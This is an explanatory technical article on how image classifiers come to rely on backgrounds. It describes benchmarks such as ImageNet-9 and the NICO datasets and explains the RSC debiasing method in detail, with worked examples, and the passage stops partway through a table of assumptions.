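# Debiasing image classifiers against background correlations: RSC, CNBB, CGN and DSL compared on animal and vehicle images

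## Why do image classifiers rely on backgrounds?

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cow" or "dog", to a photograph. Most are neural networks, which learn to do this from a large set of photographs that people have labelled. Most pictures of cows show them on grass, so a network can learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow and then mislabel a cow in the snow. Debiasing methods change the training so that the label depends more on the object and less on its surroundings. Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), ConvNet with Batch Balancing (CNBB), the Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN) and Deep Stable Learning (DSL) are four such methods, published between 2019 and 2021.

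### Empirical risk minimisation

A classifying network has two parts. The backbone turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer turns the features into a probability for each label. Both parts contain adjustable weights, written together as θ. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the *n* training images:

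$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's output. The loss $\ell$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. At each training step, the algorithm computes the loss on a batch of images and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The formula doesn't mark which pixels belong to the animal, so any feature that helps to predict the label on the training images gains influence, whether it comes from the outline of the cow or from the grass.

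Take a training set of 200 photographs, and a second set in which the proportions are the other way round:

| Photographs | Training set | Reversed set | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 90 | 10 | cow (right) |
| Cow on snow | 10 | 90 | dog (wrong) |
| Dog on grass | 10 | 90 | cow (wrong) |
| Dog on snow | 90 | 10 | dog (right) |

A rule that labels every image with grass "cow" and every image with snow "dog" gets 180 of the 200 training images right (90%), but only 20 of the reversed set (10%). Training would favour such a rule because it lowers the loss. A network that gives each animal a probability of one half has an average loss of 0.69. One that gives 90% to the animal usually found on that background has a loss of 0.33, less than half as much, without using any information about the animal itself. On the reversed set, the same network has a loss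 of 2.08, three times the loss from equal probabilities.

The network can also use the animal's shape. Suppose that a shape feature points to the right animal in 80% of the images, equally often on either background. The best way to combine two independent clues is to add their log-odds, which are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the shape and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the background. Whenever the clues conflict, the background outweighs the shape, so the network classifies a cow on snow as a dog. The shape outweighs the background only if it is right more than 90% of the time. A perfect shape feature would make the background unnecessary, but animals in photographs are often distant or half hidden. Networks also tend to learn simple features first, and a green field is simpler than the outline of a cow.

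*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) derives the same preference in a model with three variables. A cause $X_1$ produces the target $Y$ with noise of variance σ², and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$ with noise of variance 1. A least-squares fit that predicts $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect. At σ² = 10, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, so the effect gets ten times the weight of the cause only because it is less noisy. If the process that generates $X_2$ then changes, the error of this fit can grow without limit, but a prediction from $X_1$ alone works as well as before.

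### Spurious correlation and the two kinds of shift

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere, such as the link between grass and cows in the training set above. That link is real in those 200 photographs, but Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to think it will hold in future as it did in the past. An object's context is its setting or condition, such as "on grass" or "on snow". Most contexts are backgrounds, but a pose or an attribute can also be a context.

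According to *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026), a classifier can minimise the loss using only spurious features *z* if they predict the label *y* on the training data about as well as the whole image *x* does, so that P(*y* | *z*) ≈ P(*y* | *x*).

Ordinary testing does not expose a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Researchers usually shuffle all their photographs and set some aside for the test, so the test images have the same mix of contexts as the training images. The background rule would score 90% on such a test, as it did in training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set draws its images from a different mix of contexts, and *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which the mix can differ. Under correlation shift, the same contexts occur in training and test but their link with the classes changes, as in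 the reversed set. Under diversity shift, the test images show contexts that never occurred in training, for instance cows and dogs on a beach. The background rule does not cover sand, so its output will depend on whether sand produces features closer to those of grass or of snow.

Both shifts have a numerical measure. Write *p* for the training images, *q* for the test images and *z* for the features that do not determine the label. For a *z* with separate values, such as the background in the example, the definitions of Ye and colleagues become:

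$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{one set only}} |p(z)-q(z)|$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{both sets}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|$$

Correlation shift and diversity shift each lie between 0 and 1. The share of cows among the grass pictures falls from 0.9 in the training set to 0.1 in the reversed set, and the share among the snow pictures rises by the same amount, so the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If every test picture showed a beach, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift would be 0.

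Nobody can list *z* for real photographs, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training images from test images and estimated both quantities on its learned features. Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift. They class NICO, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs labeled with their contexts, among those with correlation shift. The distinction matters for debiasing because most of the algorithms they tested beat ERM on at most one kind of shift.

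### The ImageNet-9 Background Challenge

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows an image tagger that recognises cows in Alpine pastures but misses a cow by the sea. Its five most confident tags for the seaside photograph include "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". These examples suggest that the tagger relies on the background, but a beach picture may also differ from a pasture picture in its lighting or in the animal's pose and distance. Isolating the effect of the background requires keeping the object the same and changing only the background.

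Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs commonly used to train classifiers. They grouped some of its classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images in each, and named the result ImageNet-9. Existing annotations gave them a rectangle around each object, and a segmentation algorithm, GrabCut, extracted the object's shape. They used these to make several versions of the images. One version replaces the object's rectangle with strips of the surrounding scenery, so that only background remains. In Mixed-Same, the object appears on the background of another image from its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class, so it carries no information about the label.

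The challenge's main measure, the BG-gap, is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the untouched photographs instead could also pick up errors caused by the rough edges and traces of the old background that cutting and pasting leaves in both mixed versions. The gap needs to be read alongside the two accuracies because, as Wang, Machiraju and colleagues (2022) point out in *CLAD*, a network that does badly on both versions can have a very small gap.

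In the original tests, the gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on images from the nine classes. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for newer and larger networks, including DINOv2, a family of backbones pretrained without labels.

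| Network and training data | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, nine classes only | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | Xiao and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, all of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | Xiao and colleagues |
| ResNet-152, all of ImageNet | 92.1% | 87.4% | 4.7 | Aniraj and colleagues |
| DINOv2, medium size (ViT-B) | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 | Aniraj and colleagues |
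| DINOv2, large size (ViT-L) | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 | Aniraj and colleagues |

Accuracy on random backgrounds has risen considerably since 2020. The gap has changed less and is at least four points in each of these five rows.

Networks can also learn to classify images from backgrounds alone. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks on images with the objects removed, the networks correctly classified roughly 40 to 50% of the original photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy above chance probably comes from the size of the missing object rather than the scenery, since the filled rectangle that replaced the object remains visible. A network trained only on cut-out objects, without backgrounds, still scored about 23% on the background-only images.

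The BG-gap is an average over random backgrounds, and a badly chosen background causes many more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. They searched through many backgrounds for each object, so this figure describes the worst case rather than the failure rate a user would see.

Backgrounds also reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted animals and vehicles onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers of many designs. Half of the classifiers were used to find difficult combinations. Their accuracy on airplanes was 51 points lower on buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower on clouds, and their accuracy on dogs hardly changed on any background. Li then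 gave each kind of object its own background, using the pairing that lowered accuracy most, and tested this pairing on new photographs with classifiers from the other half. The fourteen of these classifiers whose accuracy barely changed from pasting alone averaged 50.3% when objects and backgrounds were paired at random and 43.7% on the fixed pairing. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the drop. The weakness seems to be common to networks of different designs, but much of it comes from a few classes, which an average over all classes can hide.

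### Backgrounds as useful information

The background can still be useful. In the cow-and-dog example, a network with the 80% shape feature would lose ten percentage points of accuracy on photographs from the same mix if it ignored grass and snow. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives examples of both helpful and misleading context. The people in a picture may be the only way to tell whose dog it shows, and vegetation helps to identify a partly hidden spectacled bear, which eats mostly plants. But snow in a photograph of a cheetah in South Africa could lead a classifier to label it a snow leopard.

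The network of Xiao and colleagues classified about 35% of the ImageNet-9 test images correctly as full photographs but incorrectly once the object was placed on a random background. Only about 3% plainly showed the opposite pattern, in which the original background led the network to a wrong answer. The 35% figure may be somewhat too high, because the pasted images contain flaws that the full photographs lack.

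It is harder to tell how much accuracy a network loses when it stops using the background. A network trained on Mixed-Rand images, where the background predicts nothing, scored 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, against 53.6% for one trained on the original photographs. On the original photographs, it scored 73.2%, against 86.0%. Most of this 13-point loss seems to come from training on pasted pictures, because a network trained on Mixed-Same, which has the same pasting flaws but informative backgrounds, scored only 75.0% on the original photographs. The missing background information accounts for perhaps two points.

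Classifiers learn to rely on context when the training data contain too few exceptions. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues) reports that the COCO-Stuff dataset has 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 of skis without one. A classifier that uses the person to recognise skis will do well on holiday photographs and badly on photographs of a ski shop. Relying on context is therefore an error only where the correlation may change between training and use. Nobody can tell from the training images alone whether it will change, so someone has to judge that from the intended use.

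### Where the four methods intervene

ERM has three obvious places for a correction: the features inside $f_\theta$, the equal weight 1/*n* given to every image in the average, and the images $x_i$ themselves. RSC alters the features by hiding, during training, those the classifier currently relies on most. CNBB alters the image weights, setting them within each batch to balance every feature against the others. DSL, taken here to mean Deep Stable Learning (model name StableNet), also alters the image weights, but aims to remove all statistical dependence between the network's features, both linear and non-linear. CGN alters the images, using a generator with separate parts for shape, texture and background to produce new training pictures that mix these elements from different classes.

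## How are the animal and vehicle test sets built?

Testing whether a classifier depends on the background requires photographs with known backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues produced them for ImageNet-9 by cutting and pasting, which leaves visible flaws. NICO consists of unaltered photographs, each with one label for the object and another for its context. The name stands for "Non-I.I.D. Image dataset with Contexts". "I.I.D." (independent and identically distributed) refers to the usual assumption that training and test images come from the same mix. He, Shen and Cui built NICO so that researchers could break this assumption by a controlled amount (*Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*, 2019).

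### Classes and contexts

NICO has 19 classes and nearly 25,000 images. The Animal part has 12,811 images of bears, birds, cats, cows, dogs, elephants, horses, monkeys, rats and sheep. The Vehicle part has 11,403 images of airplanes, bicycles, boats, buses, cars, helicopters, motorcycles, trains and trucks. Researchers usually train a separate classifier on each part, so the network never has to distinguish animals from vehicles. Each class has nine or ten contexts. The total of 188 contexts counts each pairing of class and context separately, so "dog on snow" and "cat on snow" count as two.

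He and colleagues chose the classes from 272 candidates in MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, preferring ones that look very different from one another. To find contexts, they looked up which tags often accompany each class name in YFCC100M, a much larger collection of tagged photographs. They dropped tags that went with only a few classes, then picked by hand from the rest those that described an attribute or a setting. They searched Google and Bing images for each pair of class and context and kept the top-ranked pictures that showed both correctly. The object did not have to be in the centre. They tried to balance the contexts, but the numbers still vary, with 280 photographs of dogs on a beach, 87 of dogs in a street and only 50 of rats on snow.

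Some contexts describe the animal or vehicle itself rather than its background. Among the 100 animal pairs, 32 describe a pose, an action or a colour, such as "lying", "eating" or "white". The other 68 describe a place or the animal's surroundings, such as "in forest" or "aside people". Most vehicle contexts are places, but a few are types of vehicle, including "sailboat", "yacht" and "double decker". Errors on a new context are therefore not always caused by the background. For example, a network trained on black and brown bears may fail on white ones because the animal itself looks different.

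The contexts also overlap. Each photograph counts under only one context, but a running dog is often on grass, so leaving "on grass" out of the training data does not remove all the grass. He and colleagues list "orthogonal contexts" among their planned improvements, which presumably means contexts that vary independently of one another.

### The original settings and the dominant ratio

He and colleagues describe four ways to divide the images. Minimum bias ignores the contexts and splits the images at random. Under proportional bias, every context occurs in both training and test but in different proportions. Compositional bias leaves some of the test contexts out of a class's training images. Under adversarial bias, a context that is missing from a class's training images appears in training with other classes, which makes it misleading. For example, if the training set shows snow only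 behind other animals, the network learns to treat snow as evidence against "dog" and is then tested on dogs on snow.

For proportional bias, one context of each class is dominant, and the dominant ratio measures by how much:

$$\text{dominant ratio} = \frac{N_{\text{dominant}}}{N_{\text{minor}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{dominant}}$ is the number of images in the dominant context and $N_{\text{minor}}$ is the average number in each of the class's other contexts. Suppose "on beach" is the dominant context for dogs, with 250 training images, and each of the nine other contexts has 50. The ratio is 5:1, but the beach images make up only 36% of the 700 dog images. If the test set had a ratio of 1:5, with 10 beach images and 50 from each other context, the beach images would make up 2% of its dog images.

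The ratio describes a single class, so it does not determine how well the context predicts that class. Among NICO's animals, only horses and monkeys share "on beach" with dogs. If horses and monkeys each have 50 beach pictures in training, 250 of the 350 beach pictures show dogs, and guessing "dog" for a beach picture is right 71% of the time. Only rats have the context "in hole", so it identifies the class at any ratio.

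He et al. measured accuracy in four experiments, the fourth of which combined proportional and compositional bias. For adversarial bias, they measured only the shift in features, described below. The ordinary network in these experiments was a small convolutional network that took 64-by-64-pixel images and was not pretrained.

| Experiment | Part of NICO | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of ordinary network |
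|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum bias | Both | 8,000 at random | 2,000 at random | 49.6% (Animal), 63.0% (Vehicle) |
| Proportional bias | Animal | All contexts, ratio 5:1 | All contexts, ratio from 1:5 to 4:1 | 37.2% rising to 43.2% |
| Compositional bias | Vehicle | From 3 to 7 contexts | All contexts | 40.6% rising to 44.0% |
| Combined bias | Vehicle | 7 contexts, ratio from 1:1 to 5:1 | The other 3 contexts, ratio 1:1 | 37.1% falling to 33.7% |

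Within each experiment, accuracy falls as the mismatch between training and test data grows, but only by three to six points across the full range. Even the random split is difficult for such a small network.

To express the size of a shift as a number, He and colleagues defined the Non-I.I.D. Index. For the images $X^C$ of a class *C*, it compares the average features of the training and test images:

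$$\mathrm{NI}(C)=\left\lVert \frac{\overline{g(X^C_{\text{train}})}-\overline{g(X^C_{\text{test}})}}{\sigma\big(g(X^C)\big)}\right\rVert_2$$

Here *g* is the network's backbone, the bars denote averages, and σ is each feature's standard deviation over both sets. For vehicles, the index was 3.20 under the random split and between 4.44 and 4.90 under combined bias. A random split of the animals also gave 3.85 without any deliberate difference between the two sets, so the index measures more than contexts. He and colleagues attribute the random-split value to NICO's varied scenes and viewpoints. Overfitting may also contribute, because a network's features for its training images tend to differ from its features for new ones.

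### Later splits of the same images

Later researchers divided the same photographs differently, so a score "on NICO" can refer to quite different tests. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *DecAug*, fixed one division so that every method could be compared on the same test. They sorted the training contexts into three groups, which suits methods that need labelled groups of training data. For any given class, each context appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

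In Bai and colleagues' test set, at least eight of the ten animals appear in only one context each. The bears are white, the sheep are on roads, the rats are in holes, and the cats, dogs and horses are in streets. Only one of the seven animal contexts in the test set, "standing", also occurs in training, where it appears with other animals. Under Ye and colleagues' definitions, the difference between the training and test images is mostly diversity shift. Colour and pose also change, so the test measures more than a network's reliance on backgrounds.

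Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, built a harder split from the animal images alone. It is long-tailed, meaning that a few contexts supply most of a class's training images. It is "zero-shot" because each class has seven contexts in training and three more that appear only in the test. It is also "orthogonal", meaning that each class has, as far as possible, a different most common context.

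To create the long tail, Wang and colleagues numbered the seven training contexts of each class from *w* = 0 to *w* = 6 and kept a share of $0.02^{w/6}$ of the images in each context. If every context started with 100 images, this would leave 100, 52, 27, 14, 7, 4 and 2, so the most common context would supply about half of the training set. The planned test set has 50 images from each training context and 100 from each new one. Some classes must fall short of that, at least with the 2019 collection, because the new context "rat on snow" has only 50 images in total.

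Cats and dogs illustrate how the three properties combine. Wang and colleagues list snow as the most common training context for cats and grass as the most common for dogs. The training set has no dogs on snow and no cats on grass, but the test set has both, so a network that labels any animal on snow a cat will mislabel the dogs on snow. Of the 30 animal-context pairs that appear only in the test set, 23 have a context that occurs in training with another animal. The split is therefore largely one of correlation shift, although these contexts are new to the class they are paired with. The choice of split may help explain why Bai and colleagues attribute both kinds of shift to NICO while Ye and colleagues class it under correlation shift.

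DSL's own paper uses several datasets and a different set of terms. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, define four settings:

- In the classic setting, the training contexts supply similar numbers of images.
- In the unbalanced setting, one context supplies many more images than the others, but the proportions of the classes stay the same in every context. This requires all classes to share the same contexts, so Zhang and colleagues could not use NICO for it.
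- In the flexible setting, the contexts differ from class to class, as they do in NICO. Birds, for instance, are often in trees and fish are not.
- In the adversarial setting, a strong link between context and class reverses between training and test, as in the cow-and-dog example.

Wei, Yuan and Chen (2022), in *EiHi Net*, used a simpler split, training on eight randomly chosen contexts and testing on the other two. The following table lists the splits that have a full description.

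| Split | Contexts seen in training, per class | Test contexts | Backbone | Pretraining | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, combined bias | 7 | 3 others | Small convolutional network | None | None described |
| Bai and colleagues | 8 for most animals | Usually 1 other | ResNet-18 | None | Contexts absent from the class's training and test images |
| Wang and colleagues, Animal only | 7, long-tailed | The same 7 and 3 others | ResNet-18 or a small transformer (T2T-ViT-7) | Not stated | A separate set, make-up not stated |
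| Wei and colleagues | 8 | 2 others | ResNet and VGG networks | None | Checkpoint with the highest accuracy during training |

Researchers use the validation data to choose a method's settings and decide when to stop training. If the data contain only familiar contexts, researchers may choose a version of the network that relies on those contexts. Bai and colleagues avoid this by validating on new contexts, but one new context per class is a small sample of those a classifier could encounter.

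### The cost of the shift under ordinary training

Wei and colleagues trained four ordinary networks without pretraining, first with all contexts in both training and test and then with two contexts held out for the test. The difference in accuracy between the two setups indicates how much a debiasing method could recover. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Network | Animal, all contexts | Animal, two held out | Vehicle, all contexts | Vehicle, two held out |
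|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 41.03% | 28.56% | 53.45% | 42.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.55% | 39.55% | 70.20% | 55.16% |
| VGG-16 | 62.49% | 48.66% | 74.13% | 58.24% |
| VGG-19 | 60.22% | 46.11% | 74.59% | 57.60% |

Holding out two contexts lowers accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points. The more accurate networks lose at least as many points as ResNet-18, but a smaller share of their accuracy. On animals, ResNet-18 loses 30% of its accuracy and VGG-16 loses 22%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backgrounds, because some contexts are poses or colours. The two columns for each part of NICO also come from different test images, so the held-out contexts could be harder than average for any network.

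Wei and colleagues then strengthened the correlation between context and class for VGG-16. They kept the two test contexts, chose one of the eight training contexts as the main one and cut each of the other seven to a fifth of its size, a dominant ratio of 5:1. Accuracy fell from 48.66% to 37.83% on animals and from 58.24% to 41.85% on vehicles. However, if the contexts start out equal in size, this also removes 70% of the training images. Some of the loss must come from having less data, and measuring how much would require a comparison with a balanced training set of the same reduced size.

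Baseline accuracy varies between papers even more than the drop in accuracy caused by the shift. With ordinary training and a ResNet-18 that had no pretraining, Bai and colleagues report 75.87% on their animal test, 47 points more than the 28.56% in the table. The choice of held-out contexts is unlikely to be the main reason, since Wei and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored only 41.03% even when no context was held out. Differences in training could explain the gap (Bai and colleagues went through the training images 500 times), or one of the papers may describe its experiment incorrectly. Either way, a method's gain is meaningful only against a baseline from the same experiment.

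### NICO++

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale as *NICO++*. They criticised the original for giving each class its own list of contexts. This prevents researchers from training on one set of contexts for every class and testing on another, the standard design in domain generalisation, which studies how classifiers perform in unfamiliar settings. Other datasets that use the same contexts for every class often have only four to six, so researchers usually hold out one at a time. A result from one new context is weak evidence of how the classifier would do in others.

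NICO++ has 80 classes: 40 animals, 12 plants, 14 vehicles and 14 "substances". Ten common contexts apply to all 80 classes, including water, grass, winter and dim light. Each covers a range of related scenes, so "water" includes swimming, pools and rivers. Every class also has ten contexts of its own, which can be backgrounds, actions, colours, camera angles or accompanying objects. Zhang and colleagues searched the web with more than 32,000 phrases and downloaded over a million images. Two people checked each image, and it stayed only if both accepted it. About 232,400 images remained, nearly ten times as many as in NICO. Most of the common contexts have at least 200 images per class, and most of the class-specific contexts have at least 50.

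The standard test on NICO++ uses six common contexts for training and the other four for testing. Two flexible tests give each class two dominant contexts, twelve minor ones with 50 training images each, and four or six test contexts. In the "random" version, a context can accompany one class in training and another in the test, as snow does with cats and dogs in the split of Wang, Zhou and colleagues. The "compositional" version draws the dominant contexts from a group that never appears in the test, so a link between a dominant context and a class cannot mislead the network.

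Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the contexts change the surroundings without changing what the objects look like. Covariate shift measures how much the images differ between two sets of contexts, and concept shift estimates how often networks trained on the two sets would assign different labels. NICO++ had about the same covariate shift as PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (0.34 and 0.33), but much lower concept shift (0.15 to 0.19, compared with 0.43 to 0.54). Changing the background can therefore alter an image as much as changing the artistic style, while leaving the object easier to recognise. The comparison covers five other datasets but not the original NICO, so it does not show how much NICO++ improved on it.

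### Average and worst-group accuracy

A test set with several contexts allows more than one score. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly, so contexts with many images count for more. Average accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues define it for NICO++, gives each of the *K* test contexts the same weight. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of a class *y* and a context *c*:

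$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{acc}_k \qquad\qquad \text{worst-group} = \min_{y,\,c}\ \mathrm{acc}_{y,c}$$

The scores can differ widely. On the cow-and-dog training set, the rule that uses only the background is 90% accurate overall. It is right for 90 of the 100 grass pictures and 90 of the 100 snow pictures, so its average accuracy over the two contexts is also 90%. But it gets every cow on snow and every dog on grass wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Averaging over contexts reveals a context that is hard for all classes but can miss a context that helps one class and harms another.

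Worst-group accuracy is less reliable when the groups are small. If a network with a true accuracy of 70% in each of 100 groups were tested on 50 images per group, its worst group would typically score about 54% by chance alone. Some of NICO's vehicle pairs have fewer than 40 photographs for training and test combined, so a low score on one of them can easily be due to chance.

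## How does RSC hide the features a classifier relies on most?

At each training step, RSC finds the features that most raise the correct label's score, sets them to zero and makes the network classify the image from the rest. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for test images whose style or source differs from the training images. RSC needs no context labels.

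### The algorithm

In a ResNet-18, the last convolutional layer turns an image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells with 512 numbers in each. Each cell corresponds roughly to a region of the picture. Each of the 512 channels corresponds to a pattern that the network has learned to detect, such as a texture or a part of an animal. Write *z* for all these features and $h_y(z)$ for the score that the final layer gives to the correct label *y*. A training step then runs as follows:

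1. The network computes *z* and $h_y(z)$ for an image.
2. The algorithm computes the gradient of the score with respect to each feature, $g_i = \partial h_y(z)/\partial z_i$. This is the rate at which the score would rise if feature *i* became slightly larger.
3. It finds the threshold $q_p$ that only the top *p* percent of the gradients reach, and builds a mask:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g_i \ge q_p \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

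4. It multiplies the features by the mask, $\tilde z = z \odot m$, and the network classifies the image from $\tilde z$.
5. It computes the usual loss for this answer and updates all the weights, including those of the backbone.

RSC masks features only during training. At test time the network uses all its features, so RSC adds no parameters and does not slow the classifier down.

RSC hides whole cells or channels. The spatial version averages the gradients over the 512 channels, ranks the 49 cells and blanks out the top ones, which removes everything the network detected in those regions. The channel-wise version averages over the 49 cells, ranks the 512 channels and removes the top ones from the entire image. The channel-wise version could hide a grass texture wherever it occurs, whereas the spatial version might hide one corner of the field or the cow's head. Huang and colleagues' final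 version chooses between the two at random with equal probability.

They set *p* to 33.3%, which hides about 16 cells or 170 channels, and apply the mask to a third of the images in each batch, so about a ninth of all the features in a batch are zero. Choosing the images with the highest loss worked slightly better than choosing them at random. According to the thesis *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), the released code instead tries the mask on every image and keeps it only for those where it most reduces the probability of the correct label.

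The thesis also points out a flaw in the spatial version. A ResNet averages each channel over the 49 cells before the final layer, so a change to a channel has the same effect on the score wherever it occurs. If $W_{yk}$ is the final layer's weight from channel *k* to label *y*, the gradient is $W_{yk}/49$ in every cell. Averaging the gradient over channels therefore gives the same value for all 49 cells, and ranking them is meaningless. The code avoids this by taking the gradients from an earlier layer and shrinking the result to the right size, a step missing from the paper. Because the gradient depends only on the label and the channel, the channel-wise version selects the same channels for every picture of a cow at any given point in training.

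### A worked example

Suppose a network has five features, each with the value 1 in a photograph of a cow on grass. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the score for "cow", while the score for "dog" stays at 0. The gradient for each feature is therefore its weight. RSC hides one of the five features (*p* = 20%). In case A the network relies mostly on the grass, and in case B mostly on the outline of the cow's body.

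| Feature | Case A: gradient | Case A: weight after the step | Case B: gradient | Case B: weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2.0 | 2.00 (hidden) | 1.0 | 1.12 |
| Body outline | 1.0 | 1.12 | 2.0 | 2.00 (hidden) |
| Muzzle | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Coat | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Horns | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

With all five features, the score is 4.0 in both cases, which gives "cow" a probability of 98.2% and a loss of 0.018. Hiding the top feature reduces the score to 2.0 and the probability to 88.1%, and raises the loss to 0.127. At a learning rate of 1, each visible weight rises by 1 − 0.881 = 0.119, and the hidden one does not change. Ordinary training would have raised all five weights by only 0.018, because the probability of "cow" was already close to 1.

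RSC works as intended in case A, where the outline's weight increases relative to the grass's, but in case B the same calculation increases the grass's weight. If the step were repeated on similar photographs, the largest weight would stay the same until another caught up, and both networks would end up relying on grass and outline to a similar degree. Hiding the top feature spreads the network's reliance over more features, some of which may belong to the background.

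Photographs that break the usual pattern can do more to weaken a background feature. RSC ranks features by their effect on the correct label, so for a cow on snow it may select the grass feature, which is already zero in that picture, and hiding it changes nothing. The snow remains visible and pushes the answer towards "dog", so the update reduces the weight that links snow to dogs. For a dog on snow, RSC hides the snow, so that weight does not increase again. The exceptions therefore have more influence than in ordinary training, which should weaken a dominant background feature. But this works only if the training set contains exceptions, and it would also weaken a dominant shape feature whenever an unusual pose made the shape misleading.

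### Comparison with random dropout

Dropout, a common training technique, also sets features to zero, but it chooses them at random. This prevents features from becoming useful only in combination with particular others. In the example, hiding one random feature out of five would leave the grass visible four times out of five, so the network could keep relying on it. RSC hides the grass every time it applies the mask, until another feature has a larger gradient.

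Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on the PACS dataset to compare several ways of hiding parts of an image or its features, each at its best settings.

| What the method hides during training | Average accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 79.94% |
| Random patches of the input image (Cutout) | 80.60% |
| Random cells or channels | 81.22% |
| Random connected regions of the feature grid (DropBlock) | 82.46% |
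| Cells or channels with the largest values | 82.91% |
| Features chosen to change the output most (AdversarialDropout) | 83.07% |
| Cells or channels with the largest gradients (RSC) | 85.15% |

Hiding features at random accounts for 1.3 points of RSC's 5.2-point gain, and choosing them by their gradients accounts for the other 3.9. Choosing them by size works less well than choosing them by gradient, presumably because a feature can be large without affecting the score of the correct label.

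### The generalisation bound

Huang and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the error can differ between the training images and a new distribution *D*. For *n* training images from a distribution *S*, with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\left|L(\hat\theta_{\mathrm{RSC}};S)-L(\theta^{*}_{\mathrm{RSC}};D)\right| \le \big(2\xi(p)+1\big)\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\log(2|\Theta_{\mathrm{RSC}}|)+\log(2/\delta)\big)}{n}}$$

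Here *L* is the share of wrong answers, $\hat\theta_{\mathrm{RSC}}$ is the classifier RSC finds, and $\theta^{*}_{\mathrm{RSC}}$ is the best available classifier for the training distribution. $\Theta_{\mathrm{RSC}}$ is the set of classifiers to choose from. The term ξ(*p*) limits how much the error of these classifiers changes when the top *p* percent of features are removed. When ξ(*p*) = 0, the formula becomes the standard bound for test images from the same distribution as the training images.

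A second result concerns whether RSC makes ξ(*p*) small. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the training loss with the top features hidden minus the loss with all features visible, at step *t*. Then:

$$\Gamma_{t+1} = \Gamma_t - \Big(1-\frac{1}{\gamma_t}\Big)\,\lVert\tilde g\rVert_2^2\,\eta$$

In this formula, $\gamma_t$ is the factor by which hiding the features raises the loss, $\tilde g$ is the gradient that updates the weights and η is the learning rate. Since $\gamma_t$ is greater than 1, the difference Γ shrinks at every step, falling from 0.109 to 0.069 after one step in the worked example. On PACS, Huang and colleagues saw it fall steadily after the first pass through the data. Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023) also saw it fall when they reran RSC for *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*. But in the worked example, Γ falls by the same amount whether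 RSC hides the grass or the outline. A small Γ shows that the network can do without its dominant features on the training images, whatever those features are.

Both results depend on assumptions, which Huang and colleagues illustrate in their supplement with the example of a cat. Ears, paws and fur are part of the concept of a cat, while "sitting by the window" is incidental.

| Assumption | Does it hold when backgrounds shift? |
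|---|---|
| The set of classifiers is finite, there are two labels, and each answer counts as right or wrong | A simplification that has little to do with backgrounds |
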